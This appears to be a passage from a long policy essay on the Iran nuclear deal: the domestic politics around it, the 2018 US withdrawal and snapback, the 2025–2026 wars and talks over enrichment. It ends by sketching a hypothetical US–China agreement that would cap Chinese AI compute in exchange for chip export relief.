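The deal promised eventual equal status more clearly, and Rouhani's government could present this as an agreed end to discrimination. But the deal also confirmed that Iran would have a lower status until then, with its main enrichment limits lasting up to 15 years.

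The clause saying that the deal set no precedent also helped both sides. The United States could tell Saudi Arabia or South Korea that letting Iran keep centrifuges did not entitle them to their own, and Iran could say that accepting a 3.67% ceiling on enrichment had not changed its obligations, or any other country's, under the NPT.

This ambiguity was sensible, because the deal could work without settling whether Iran had a legal right to enrich. Inspectors could check Iran's centrifuges against the limit of 5,060 either way. The legal question would become pressing only if the limits expired or the exchange broke down. Iran would then claim that it was free to expand, and the other governments would need some other ground for objecting.

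### Parliament's bill and Khamenei's nine conditions

The deal had many opponents in Iran's parliament, the Majlis, which set up a special commission to review it. On 13 October 2015 the Majlis voted 161 to 59, with 13 abstentions, for a bill on carrying out the deal, which included nine provisions on how the government should proceed. The Guardian Council, which vets legislation, then approved the bill, and on 21 October the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, gave the deal his conditional consent, as Iran Watch's *Supreme Leader Conditionally Endorses Nuclear Deal* (2015) records.

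Khamenei gave his consent in a letter to Rouhani, which the United States Institute of Peace published in English in USIP's *Khamenei Approves Nuclear Deal*. He thanked the negotiators, but also the critics who had pointed out the deal's weak points and the members of parliament who had adopted a "cautious bill". He warned that the deal had ambiguities and "structural weaknesses" that could do Iran great damage without constant monitoring. He then set nine conditions, several of which fitted the deal badly:

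| Khamenei's condition | What the deal provided or what happened |
|---|---|
| The US president and the EU must declare in writing that sanctions are fully lifted | The United States stopped applying many sanctions but left the laws behind them in force |
| Any new sanctions within eight years, even over terrorism or human rights, count as a breach, and Iran must then stop carrying out the deal | The deal restricted only nuclear-related sanctions |
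| Work on the Arak reactor and the exchange of enriched uranium must wait until the IAEA closes its file on past weapons work | The IAEA's board closed the file in December 2015 |
| Changes at Arak also require a firm agreement on a replacement design | The other parties promised to help design and build one |
| Iran must exchange its enriched uranium for concentrate gradually, in several stages | One ship took more than 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia in December 2015 |
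| Officials must plan for 190,000 SWU of enrichment capacity within 15 years | Iran could use about 4,550 SWU a year for the first ten years |
| Research must ensure that Iran has the technology it needs after eight years | Iran could test a few newer centrifuges, with more freedom after 8½ years |
| Iran will not accept the other side's interpretation of ambiguous passages | The Joint Commission, which included all the parties, handled disputes |
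| A panel in Tehran must monitor whether the other side keeps its promises | The deal left this to Iran |

The translation in Critical Threats' *In letter to Rouhani, Supreme Leader Khamenei approves the implementation* (2015) matches on all these points. The condition about new sanctions was the most demanding. On 17 January 2016, a day after relief began, the United States imposed sanctions on 11 people and companies linked to Iran's missile programme. On a literal reading of Khamenei's letter, the government then had to stop carrying out the deal, but Iran protested and continued to carry it out.

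The conditions therefore served more to protect Khamenei than to set terms for the deal. The other parties had not agreed to them, and his own government did not enforce them all. But they let him point to his approval if the deal succeeded and to his written warning to Rouhani if it failed.

### What 190,000 SWU would have meant

Khamenei's target of 190,000 SWU a year was about 42 times the capacity the deal initially allowed. Goldston calculated that each IR-6 centrifuge could produce 5.2 SWU a year, so Iran would have needed about 36,500 of them to reach the target. A plant of that size could have fuelled one large power reactor, like the one at Bushehr, with some capacity left over.

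The target was barely compatible with the deal. Such a plant would produce about 40,800 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67% each year, or 112 kilograms a day. It would reach the 203-kilogram limit on Iran's stock in less than two days unless Iran exported the uranium or turned it into approved fuel as fast as the plant made it. Khamenei was planning for roughly the time when the main limits would end. His 15 years would have ended in October 2030, and the stock limit was due to expire in January 2031.

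Iranian and American officials could thus each defend the same timetable at home. Supporters in Washington emphasised that, until 2026, Iran would need at least a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb, while Khamenei could present those years to Iranians as preparation for industrial enrichment. Both accounts were true because the limits would expire, which helped the deal pass in Iran but gave its American critics a strong argument.

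### Rouhani's list of achievements

Rouhani was far more enthusiastic than Khamenei. In his January 2016 letter to the supreme leader, published by The Iran Primer, he listed 11 achievements and put nuclear rights first. He wrote that the deal had fulfilled Iranians' demand for their "absolute right to peaceful nuclear activity" and that the whole world now recognised the programme. The second achievement on his list was that Iran would continue enrichment and join the international producers of nuclear fuel.

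Sanctions relief came only ninth and tenth on the list. Before them, Rouhani recast several of Iran's concessions as progress. Iran had removed the core of the Arak reactor, and he described this as converting it into a "modern and advanced reactor". Iran also had to send most of its enriched uranium abroad, and Rouhani wrote that it would join the few countries that export such materials. The letter doesn't mention the limits of 5,060 centrifuges and 3.67% enrichment. He also claimed that the United States had failed to end enrichment, close the Fordow plant or stop Iran's nuclear research.

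Tehran's account was partly accurate. The United States had sought to stop enrichment altogether but accepted a deal that let it continue. The Security Council had dropped its order to suspend enrichment. Fordow stayed open, though without uranium. But "absolute right" misdescribed the text, which made Iran's full enjoyment of its nuclear rights depend on successful implementation of the deal.

This presentation probably made the deal possible at home. Iran's leaders had called enrichment a national right for over a decade, and a text that denied the right or ended the activity would have forced them to admit defeat. The agreed wording let Rouhani claim victory, Khamenei consent while keeping his distance, and sceptics in parliament vote for a bill that ordered the government to be careful. It did not require the other parties to allow Iran more centrifuges or more money.

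### When the relief failed

Acceptance of enrichment could not replace the economic benefits that Rouhani had also promised. After the United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran lost the ninth achievement on his list and most of the value of the tenth. The first was also in doubt, because the Trump administration again demanded that Iran stop enriching. The United States had only agreed to tolerate enrichment in 2015, and a new president could withdraw that tolerance as easily as a sanctions waiver.

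The limits were then easier to abandon because Iran's leaders had presented them as voluntary steps taken in exchange for sanctions relief. Iran could drop them without admitting that it had broken a rule. Enrichment was also the only achievement on the leaders' list that Iran could expand by itself. In December 2020 parliament, by then dominated by the deal's opponents, passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% and an end to the extra inspections unless sanctions relief returned. Rouhani objected that the law would harm diplomacy, but his government had to carry it out.

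By praising enrichment as a victory for years, Tehran also made it harder to give up. A government that has called an activity an absolute right finds it hard to trade away, even when the programme brings in little income and attracts sanctions. This became a serious problem when the United States made zero enrichment its main demand.

### Zero enrichment in the talks of 2025 and 2026

New talks between the United States and Iran began in Oman on 12 April 2025. Steve Witkoff, the US envoy, suggested on 14 April that Iran could keep enriching uranium to 3.67%, but the next day he said that it must eliminate its enrichment programme. By May he was ruling out even 1%. Iran offered to discuss enrichment levels and uranium stocks but refused to give up enrichment. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next planned round of talks.

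The American and Israeli strikes stopped enrichment but did not settle the dispute over Iran's right to enrich. When the two governments met in Islamabad in April 2026, during a ceasefire in a second war, the United States reportedly proposed that Iran suspend all nuclear activity for 20 years. Iran offered three to five, according to Morning Star. This looked like progress, because a suspension of any length lets the United States say that Iran is not enriching and lets Iran say that it has only postponed the use of its right. If both sides accept that formula, they can negotiate over how long the suspension lasts instead of whether the right exists.

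Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) reported that by early June the talks were focused on enrichment limits, the uranium stockpile, dismantling key sites and snap inspections. Iran still wanted a written right to enrich, and on 12 June its state news agency, IRNA, said negotiators would press for the final agreement to include that right and let Iran keep its enriched material. AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* also quotes Israel's contrary account that President Trump had promised to have the material removed from Iran.

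The memorandum that the two presidents signed on 17 June postponed the dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that Iran agreed to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program". The two sides left curbs on enrichment for a final deal. As with the wording of 2015, both governments could accept this phrase. No enrichment was known to be taking place at the time, so the United States had a pause in practice, although Iran had not promised to end anything.

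According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, the memorandum said Iran would at least dilute its existing enriched uranium on its own territory under IAEA supervision, and the United States would end all types of sanctions as part of the exchange. The negotiators failed to turn this into a final agreement by the 17 August deadline.

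The US demand then became unclear. On 6 October Vice President JD Vance called for Iran to do "something meaningful on their enrichment capacity" and questioned why it needed uranium enriched to 60%. According to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026), he might have been dropping the demand for zero enrichment, or only describing a first step towards ending the war. A demand for a reduction implies that Iran may keep some enrichment capacity, but Vance did not say so.

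By late November the United States reportedly wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched stockpile and not resume enrichment. This comes from an Al Arabiya account, based on one unnamed source and relayed in Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). If the account is right, the United States had moved from a suspension with an end date back towards a permanent ban, the position hardest to reconcile with Iran's claim to a right to enrich.

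Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the two sides could find a fair formula on enrichment within a broader agreement. He was willing to discuss the 60% uranium but not to send it abroad. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had also ruled that out earlier that month, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In 2015 Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and called the shipment an export. Araghchi said in 2026 that he worried any agreement might collapse within two months and war resume.

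At the Doha Forum on the weekend of 5 December, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that NPT members had the right to enrich uranium up to "three point something percent", which revived the old confusion between a right and a limit. The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* reported his suggestion that Iran might reopen the Strait of Hormuz if the United States accepted its right to civilian enrichment. Iranian state television's Press TV welcomed his recognition of the right in *UN chief recognizes Iran’s right to enrich uranium under NPT* (2026). A day later, it carried the Iranian mission's objection to the limit in *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026).

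The mission was right that the NPT sets no percentage. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran refutes UN chief's claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, cites analysts who think Guterres may have had the 2015 deal's 3.67% ceiling in mind. If so, he had treated a temporary limit on one country as a general rule, and the deal's clause denying any precedent was meant to prevent that. The mission said that members could enrich to 20% for medical isotopes and above 20% for naval propulsion. Others want a numerical limit because 20% uranium needs little further enrichment to become bomb material, so a limit based only on peaceful purpose would leave very little warning time.

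On 6 December Iranian media published Araghchi's latest terms. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that he wanted the United States either to meet seven Iranian demands or to take confidence-building steps so that technical talks on the demands could begin. He said that "the path of diplomacy is not closed" and that Iran was also ready for another war.

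## The US withdrawal in 2018 and the end of the exchange

By January 2016, Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and disabled the core of the Arak reactor. In return, American presidents were supposed to keep waiving sanctions for years. Iran therefore needed a credible commitment from the United States, a promise it had reason to believe even after it had done its own part.

A government can have good reason to make a promise but also good reason to break it once the other side has acted. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. World Commerce Review's *A way out via the Strait of Hormuz* applies the idea to Iran, arguing that once Iran had given up things it could not get back, the United States would be tempted to reimpose sanctions and push for more concessions.

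*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro) argues that a state that wants to coerce another must credibly threaten to punish defiance and credibly promise restraint if the other complies. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024), which uses the bargaining with Iran as a case, argues that even severe, believable threats can fail when the promise of restraint is not credible. With sanctions, the two requirements conflict. The more easily the United States could impose them, the more Iran had to fear from refusing a deal, but the less it could count on relief after accepting one.

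Iran's only leverage over the United States came from the steps it could reverse, such as putting its centrifuges into storage. Fear that Iran would reverse them might still have led an American president to keep the promise of sanctions relief, but only if that president valued the limits on Iran's nuclear program.

The promise of sanctions relief also had to last through four US presidential elections, because several of the main limits ran until January 2031. If each election had a one-in-four chance of producing a president who would leave the deal, the chance of the relief lasting through all four was (3/4)^4, or about 32%.

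### A political commitment

The deal was an unsigned political commitment, so the governments had no legal obligation to keep their promises. Weybrecht (2015), in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, quotes a State Department letter to Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, who had asked why the copy sent to Congress lacked signatures. The department replied that the deal was "not a treaty or an executive agreement" and that its success would depend on verification and on Iran's understanding that the United States could reimpose sanctions and "ramp up" the pressure. The threat of sanctions gave Iran a reason to keep its promises, but it gave Iran no reason to expect the United States to do the same.

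President Obama had little chance of getting a treaty, because treaties need a two-thirds majority in the Senate and 34 of its 100 members can block one. An agreement approved by ordinary vote in both houses would, in practice, have needed 60 senators. In March 2015, while the talks were still under way, 47 Republican senators, including Cotton and Hatch, warned in *An Open Letter to the Leaders of the Islamic Republic of Iran* that the next president could revoke any agreement Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen".

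Obama instead relied on his existing waiver powers. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of May 2015 delayed the waivers while Congress reviewed the deal, but opponents would have needed a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. As Weybrecht pointed out, a later president could use the same discretion to restore the sanctions.

The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) explains why it is unclear whether the UN Security Council made the deal binding by endorsing it in resolution 2231. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions but not its recommendations. The Council clearly decided to lift the UN sanctions, but the resolution only "calls upon" members to avoid undermining the deal. In 1971 the International Court of Justice held that a passage beginning with those words was binding, though it relied on the history of that case,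 which concerned South Africa. European officials argued that the endorsement made the deal binding, but both the Obama and Trump administrations treated the deal as non-binding.

### The dispute procedure

Under paragraph 36 of the deal, a party that thought another was breaking its commitments could complain to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve the matter. The complaint could then go to the foreign ministers for another 15 days, to a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion, or to both. The commission had up to five more days to consider the board's opinion.

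If the complaining party was still not satisfied after these 35 days, and it considered the failure significant, it could stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both. The parties could extend the first two stages by consensus.

A notification to the Council started snapback, the procedure for restoring the old UN sanctions. The Western governments wanted it because Russia or China might otherwise protect Iran with a veto if Iran cheated. Under resolution 2231, the UN Security Council had 30 days to vote on a draft that would continue the sanctions relief. Any member could submit the draft, and if nobody did so within ten days, the Council's president had to. The voting rules were the usual ones, but the question was reversed:

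| | Ordinary sanctions vote | Snapback vote |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal before the Council | Impose sanctions | Continue the relief |
| Needed to pass | Nine votes of 15 and no veto | Nine votes of 15 and no veto |
| Result if it fails | No sanctions | The old sanctions return |
| Power of one permanent member | Can prevent sanctions | Can restore sanctions |

A permanent member with a complaint could thus restore the UN sanctions by vetoing the draft. The process would take about 65 days if nobody extended it, and would stop if the complaining state told the Council that the problem was resolved. Under the resolution, restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to existing contracts, but only if the business was consistent with the old resolutions as well as with the deal, so companies had no such protection for business that the old resolutions had prohibited.

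Iran could also complain under paragraph 36, but the last stage, referral to the UN Security Council, was useless to it. If Iran had told the Council that the United States was withholding sanctions relief, the Council would have voted on whether to continue Iran's relief from UN sanctions. The United States could have vetoed that resolution, which would have brought the UN sanctions back.

If sanctions returned, Iran's only real remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments. The deal's text twice recorded Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to cease its commitments "in whole or in part". Iran could then expand its nuclear programme, but it had no way to make anyone restore its oil sales.

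### How the United States left

Donald Trump had promised during his 2016 campaign to withdraw from the deal. On 13 October 2017 he declined to certify to Congress that the sanctions relief was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done. This gave Congress, where Republicans controlled both houses, a fast way to reimpose the sanctions, but Congress did not use it. Two Republican senators, Bob Corker and Tom Cotton, outlined a bill that would have restored US sanctions automatically if Iran exceeded the deal's limits, even after those limits expired, but they never introduced it.

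In January 2018 Trump set four conditions for staying in the deal: inspectors would get immediate access wherever they asked to go, Iran would never come close to having a nuclear weapon, the deal's limits would have no expiry dates, and Iran's missile programme would face severe sanctions. British, French and German officials spent months negotiating a supplement with Brian Hook of the State Department. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* quotes a senior department official who told reporters after the talks had failed, "We got close". In April, Pompeo and John Bolton, who had both opposed the deal, became secretary of state and national security adviser.

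Trump announced the US withdrawal on 8 May 2018 in *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Trump, 2018). He called the expiry dates "totally unacceptable" and complained that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. The deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, and he said Iran had used its new funds for both. He also cited the archive Israel had taken from Tehran as proof that Iran had lied about wanting only peaceful nuclear energy.

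Most of these were objections to the terms of the deal. Trump said that Iran could soon be on the verge of a bomb "even if Iran fully complies", and Hook had told reporters on 21 March that Iran was complying. Trump was right that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles, but the other parties had never promised otherwise. He called it a "horrible, one-sided deal", meaning that the United States had given too much for too little, although only Iran had accepted limits.

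This helps explain why Trump bypassed paragraph 36. The procedure dealt with failures to carry out the deal, so it did not cover complaints about Syria or about expiry dates that the United States had accepted. The Congressional Research Service noted that accusing Iran of cheating without support from the IAEA would have raised questions. The deal contained no withdrawal clause. Trump ordered his officials to restore the sanctions that his predecessor had lifted, which did not require a vote in Congress.

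Trump could also have tried to end the relief from UN sanctions in 2018, when nobody disputed that the United States was a party to the deal. He did not, which let the remaining parties keep the deal formally in force, and they still expected Iran to observe the limits.

### Oil exports and Europe's response

The United States restored its secondary sanctions and gave foreign companies between 90 and 180 days to end their business with Iran. The last deadline was 4 November 2018. The French oil company Total pulled out of a large Iranian gas project. It had explained that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing.

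Washington temporarily exempted eight buyers of Iranian oil, including China and India, from US sanctions, then ended the exemptions in early May 2019. Most estimates put Iran's crude exports that summer below half a million barrels a day, down from about 2.5 million before the withdrawal. The estimates varied because tankers had begun switching off their tracking devices. Exports recovered considerably from 2021, mainly through discounted sales to China, but the investment Iran had expected did not return.

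The EU tried to protect its companies with a blocking regulation, first adopted in 1996 against US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The regulation forbids European companies to obey the American laws it lists and bars European courts from enforcing judgments based on them. In August 2018 the EU extended it to the restored sanctions. Companies still left Iran, because losing access to American banks could ruin them, while a European fine was uncertain and they could usually say they were leaving for commercial reasons.

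Earlier European protests had succeeded by changing American policy. In 1982 the United States issued rules meant to obstruct a gas pipeline from Siberia, but withdrew them the same year. In 1997 it agreed to waive parts of its Cuba sanctions in return for the EU suspending a trade complaint. But the Trump administration wanted European companies to leave Iran, because that was how the sanctions put pressure on the country.

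In January 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom also set up a trading company, INSTEX, to allow trade with Iran without payments crossing its border. If one German company sold medicine to Iran and another bought Iranian pistachios, the pistachio buyer would pay the medicine seller in Germany, and the medicine buyer would pay the pistachio seller in Iran. This works only when trade in the two directions roughly balances, but Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil. INSTEX also handled only goods such as food and medicine, which US sanctions largely exempted. It completed one transaction, in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

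### Iran's breaches from 2019

Within hours of Trump's announcement, Rouhani said Iran would stay in the deal if it still received the economic benefits, but he told nuclear officials to prepare to restart suspended work. Some members of parliament burned copies of the deal in the chamber. Iran then kept to the main limits for another year while its oil income fell.

For that year, Iran kept to the deal's limits while under US sanctions. This was the outcome Iran had most reason to fear when it agreed to act first. Waiting was still reasonable, because Europe might find a way to restore trade and Trump might lose the next election. But Iran also lost a lot by waiting, and its patience gave the United States little reason to return to the deal.

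On 8 May 2019, exactly a year after the withdrawal, Iran announced that it would stop observing the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. It gave the other parties 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking links, then took further steps at intervals of about 60 days:

| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300 kg stock limit and enriched uranium to about 4.5% |
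| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Stopped recognising any limit on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20% |
| February 2021 | Ended the deal's extra inspections |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60% |

Iran argued that it was using the remedy in paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal, and promised to reverse each step if sanctions relief resumed. This argument was stronger in 2019 than in 2021. Enriching uranium to 4.5% in 2019 put pressure on Europe with little risk of a bomb. In 2021 Iran enriched to 60%, for which it had no comparable civilian need, and the knowledge it gained from the accompanying research could not be reversed.

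The European governments rejected Iran's argument and triggered the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020. They did not want to complete it, because the last step would have destroyed what remained of the deal. On 4 February they extended the discussions indefinitely, as Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows.

That August the Trump administration tried to use snapback itself. It argued that resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant and that leaving the deal had not changed the resolution. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, and the Council took no action. The order Trump signed in 2018 supported their position, since it was explicitly about "ceasing United States participation". Because he had avoided the deal's procedures when he left, he lost the use of snapback, the most powerful of them.

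Iran's breakout time had already fallen to about four months by February 2020. Enrichment to 60% made it much shorter. By the formula used earlier, with waste at 20%, each kilogram of 90% uranium made from 60% material needs

1.758 + (0.75 × 0.832) − (1.75 × 0.081) ≈ 2.24 SWU.

Producing the 27.8 kilograms needed for a bomb therefore takes about 62 SWU, compared with 5,360 when starting from natural uranium. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges allowed under the deal could in principle do that in five days. A government hoping to respond would in practice have had days or weeks, compared with about a year under the deal.

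### The talks over guarantees

Joe Biden took office in January 2021 wanting to restore the deal, and talks opened in Vienna that April. European diplomats carried messages between the Iranian and American delegations because Iran would not meet the Americans directly. Under a restored deal, Iran would have to ship out or dilute uranium again and put its newer centrifuges out of use. It wanted a guarantee that the next president would not withdraw as Trump had.

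Biden could promise to keep waiving sanctions during his own term, but, like Obama, he could not guarantee that his successor would do the same, and he had no prospect of getting the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty. Iran reportedly asked to store its new centrifuges under seal instead of destroying them, so that it could respond quickly if the United States left again. This was a sensible way for Iran to protect itself, but it would have weakened the deal for the United States, because being able to restart quickly would have shortened Iran's breakout time.

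The governments came close to agreeing on a text in March 2022 and again in August. The talks failed partly over guarantees and partly over other disputes, including the US listing of the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation and the IAEA's investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. The 2018 withdrawal had made every other concession harder for Iran, because it had to consider how long the sanctions relief would last.

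### The 2025 war and the European snapback

In 2025, with Trump back in office, the United States and Iran negotiated again. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iran then suspended inspectors' access to the bombed sites. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes this as a violation of Iran's safeguards agreement.

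Under resolution 2231, the UN's restrictions and the snapback procedure were due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal came into effect. France, Germany and the United Kingdom offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 28 August they notified the Security Council of significant non-performance by Iran.

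Snapback then worked as its designers had intended. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained, so the draft was five votes short of passing even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. The old UN sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September.

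Iran, Russia and China called this invalid. They argued that the Europeans had not completed the dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves. The Europeans had kept sanctions that they were due to lift in October 2023, citing Iran's breaches. Each side could point to an earlier failure by the other, and the order of events supported Iran's case. But Iran's breaches of the enrichment limits were far larger than the Europeans' failure to lift sanctions.

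Snapback also came too late to deter Iran, because the United States had already taken away most of the sanctions relief that Iran stood to lose. On 18 October Iran declared that the deal and all its restrictions had ended. The Western governments replied that the old resolutions remained in force, because resolution 2231's expiry date did not apply if snapback had taken place.

### The 2026 war and the June memorandum

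The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases, and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for the Persian Gulf's oil. The two sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April.

The memorandum that followed in June had 14 points. According to Reuters' *Explainer-Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026), it declared the war over and the strait open, but analysts found its wording vague on key points. The memorandum left the nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions to a second round of talks with a 60-day deadline.

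The arrangement broke down in three weeks. On 7 July the United States revoked the licence for Iranian oil sales and began new air strikes. Trump called the ceasefire "over", and on 13 July he announced that he was restoring a naval blockade of Iran. The United States justified these steps by saying that Iran had been firing on commercial ships. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reports that Iran accused the United States of violating the memorandum from the start and said it would now follow a principle of "commitment for commitment". *US MoU commitments broken the moment they were spoken* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, blamed the American strikes and the restored sanctions. In July 2026 there was no record accepted by both governments that was comparable to the IAEA reports, which had shown in 2018 which side was keeping its promises.

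After the second round of talks lapsed on 17 August, Iran and the United States could not agree on who should act first. Iran wanted sanctions relief and the release of frozen assets before it would discuss its nuclear programme. By November the Trump administration was seeking nuclear concessions at the start, according to Al-Monitor. Iran had gone first in 2015 but was no longer willing to do so.

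Vice President JD Vance proposed direct talks in a letter to Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the letter positive on 31 October but saw no need for a meeting yet. Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. On 12 November Trump told Vance to focus on crime and corruption in American cities instead, and wrote that the United States did not need a deal because "we've got their money".

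In early December Araghchi offered to negotiate on the basis of the June memorandum if he was confident that Washington was serious. The same day, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said that only five or six ships were crossing the strait each day, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Iran and the United States were still exchanging occasional strikes. Araghchi said on 6 December that "there is no trust," according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

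### Why the exchange collapsed

Western uncertainty about whether Iran would comply is a poor explanation for the US withdrawal. *Isolation* (2025), an essay on Iran's economy, holds that this uncertainty was the most immediate problem, and it was a serious one in 2013. But by 2018 inspectors had reported for two years that Iran was keeping the limits, and the American official in charge of the negotiations with Europe agreed.

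*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that Obama contributed to the withdrawal by seeking neither a treaty nor a vote of approval in Congress, and by not even having the deal signed. A treaty would have made withdrawal more awkward, but the United States has also left treaties that the Senate had approved, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. The argument is stronger if it rests on the votes a treaty would have needed. A deal backed by 67 senators would have had many Republican supporters, which would have made leaving politically harder for a Republican president. But 47 senators were already opposed in March 2015, so that deal was not available.

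So the deal's legal form was largely a result of partisan division, which explains more of the withdrawal than the legal form does. The Stimson Center's *An Acute Power Imbalance Helped Doom the Iran Nuclear Deal* describes how the deal became deeply partisan in the United States, and the timing fits, since the withdrawal followed a change of party in the White House. But a Republican Congress had the chance to restore sanctions in late 2017 and didn't take it. The decision to withdraw was Trump's, and another Republican president might have kept the sanctions waivers while complaining about them.

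Trump said he withdrew because of the deal's narrow scope and its expiry dates. These gave opponents real arguments, and a deal that also covered missiles would have been easier to defend in Washington, though it is doubtful that Iran would have signed it. The expiry dates did not require a decision in 2018, because the first important ones were more than five years away and European governments were offering to address them. In 2026, Trump also accepted a memorandum that postponed the nuclear questions altogether. His objections to the scope of the 2015 deal may have been sincere, but he doesn't seem to have insisted on a broader scope before signing any agreement.

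Trump could act on his objections so readily because sanctions relief was easy to reverse. He needed no vote, no finding of a breach and no foreign government's consent. The events of 2026 strengthen this explanation, because the administration that issued the oil licence in June revoked it in July, without an election in between.

The Stimson Center considers the deal's imbalance a basic flaw, because Iran had to give up much of its nuclear programme while the United States only had to suspend part of its sanctions. The United States, whose own programme was not limited, left first, and Iran, which had given up far more capacity, stayed for another year.

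The United States also abandoned both missile treaties, which had limited each side, so one-sidedness alone does not explain the 2018 withdrawal. It left those treaties because it wanted to free its own weapons from limits. The Iran deal put no limits on US weapons, but leaving it allowed Washington to pressure Iran with sanctions again. In exchange, the United States would lose the limits on Iran's programme, though not immediately, and Trump expected the pressure to produce a better deal before that loss mattered.

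The deal's negotiators had prepared mainly for Iran to take the sanctions relief and then cheat. They gave inspectors daily access to Natanz and created a procedure for restoring UN sanctions that Russia and China could not veto. Iran's only leverage against an American withdrawal was its ability to use its centrifuges to exceed the deal's enrichment limits. It eventually did so to put pressure on President Trump, but he had already decided that he could do without the limits.

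## A Chinese compute cap in exchange for chip relief

No government appears to have proposed that China alone cap its compute in exchange for looser US chip controls. The best-known plans for international AI agreements take other forms, so the terms of such an exchange are still hypothetical.

### What each side would promise

The Iran deal combined several limits, because cutting only the centrifuges or only the uranium stock would have left a breakout time of about half a year. A compute agreement would need a counterpart for most of them:

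| | Iran deal | Compute exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 5,060 centrifuges | AI chips held, converted to a common unit |
| Type of machine | IR-1s only | Chips up to a set performance |
| Permitted use | Enrichment to 3.67% | A maximum number of operations in one training run |
| Permitted sites | Natanz | Declared data centres |
| New equipment | Procurement channel | Registered imports and domestic production |
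| Payment | Relief from oil, banking and trade sanctions | Licences for AI chips, chipmaking equipment or both |
| Left unlimited | Other parties' enrichment | American chips and training runs |

China could cap training runs, chips or both. The H200, an Nvidia chip that the United States already licenses for sale to China, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Suppose China agreed to train no model with more than 10^26 operations and to hold no more than a million H200s or their equivalent. At 40% of full speed, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. They could finish a run ten times the limit in 29 days, whereas the Iran deal aimed to give other governments a year to respond.

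To get a year's warning of a run that size, the United States would have to limit China to about 79,000 chips. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think-tank CNAS, estimates that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026 alone. China is very unlikely to accept such a low limit, since the same chips also run AI services for the public. A cap high enough for ordinary business would let China carry out a large training run quickly, and inspectors could rule one out only by knowing what the chips were doing.

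The parties would also have to decide which chips count as Chinese. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad and also place their own chips there. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's licensed allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside the mainland. A limit on chips inside China would miss those that Chinese companies rent or own abroad, so the cap would have to cover all the chips they use, wherever they are.

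A "training run" is hard to define too. A developer could split a large run between several companies, or train a small model on the outputs of a bigger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists such methods as ways around existing thresholds. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but regulators rely on the figures developers report.

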